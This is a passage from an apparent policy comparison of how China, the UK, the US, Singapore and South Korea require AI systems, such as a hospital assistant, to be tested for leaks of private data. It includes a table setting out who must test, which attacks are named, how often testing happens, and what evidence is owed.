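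**China** distinguishes most clearly between the hospital's two years. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they would not cover an assistant for staff alone but would probably cover one for patients. The national standard for such services, in force since November 2025, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on subjects that include privacy. When people check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. An assistant could therefore reveal another patient's history in one answer out of 1,000 and still pass. In both years, the privacy law separately requires an impact assessment before the hospital uses health records.

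China has the most detailed test of the three countries, but it measures how often answers are unacceptable, not whether particular training records can be extracted. The advice in Singapore and South Korea addresses extraction more directly, but the hospital could ignore it until a leak happened.

### Who has to test, and what they have to show

| Rule and status | Who must test | Attacks named | Frequency | Independence | Evidence owed |
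|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR (law) with the ICO's toolkit (guidance) | Anyone who handles personal data | Model inversion, membership inference | Regularly | Toolkit expects some outside reviews | Impact assessment where the risk is high; records for an audit |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code (voluntary) | Developers and operators that adopt them | Model inversion, membership inference, reverse-engineering of training data | Before release; after major updates if possible | Recommended | Audit trail; sharing test findings is recommended |
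| British secure data environments (condition of access) | Staff or researchers, where release is allowed | Membership and attribute inference | Before a model leaves | Staff make the decision | Attack results |
| FDA device rules (law and guidance) | Makers of connected devices | Model inversion and data leakage, in the 2025 draft | Before the application, then at intervals | Maker reports how independent the testers were | Test report |
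| HIPAA security rule (2025 proposal) | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | None | Every 12 months | Qualified tester | Written records |
| New York financial rule (law) | Firms under the state's financial regulator | None | Yearly | Qualified employee or outsider | Yearly statement on compliance |
| California audit rule (law) | Businesses with high-risk data use | None | Yearly, after the first deadline | Independent auditor, who may be an employee | Certification to the state |
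| NIST Generative AI Profile (voluntary) | Nobody | Output of training data, membership inference | Not fixed | Not fixed | None |
| Singapore's AI security guidelines (voluntary) | Nobody | Attacks on AI models in general | Over the system's life | Not fixed | None |
| South Korea's AI and privacy laws | No specific leak test | None in the laws; memorisation in guidance | Not fixed | Not fixed | Breach report; risk plan for high-impact uses |
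| China's generative AI rules and standard | Providers of public services | None; privacy is a question topic | Before launch, then regularly | Provider or outside body | Assessment results for the regulator |
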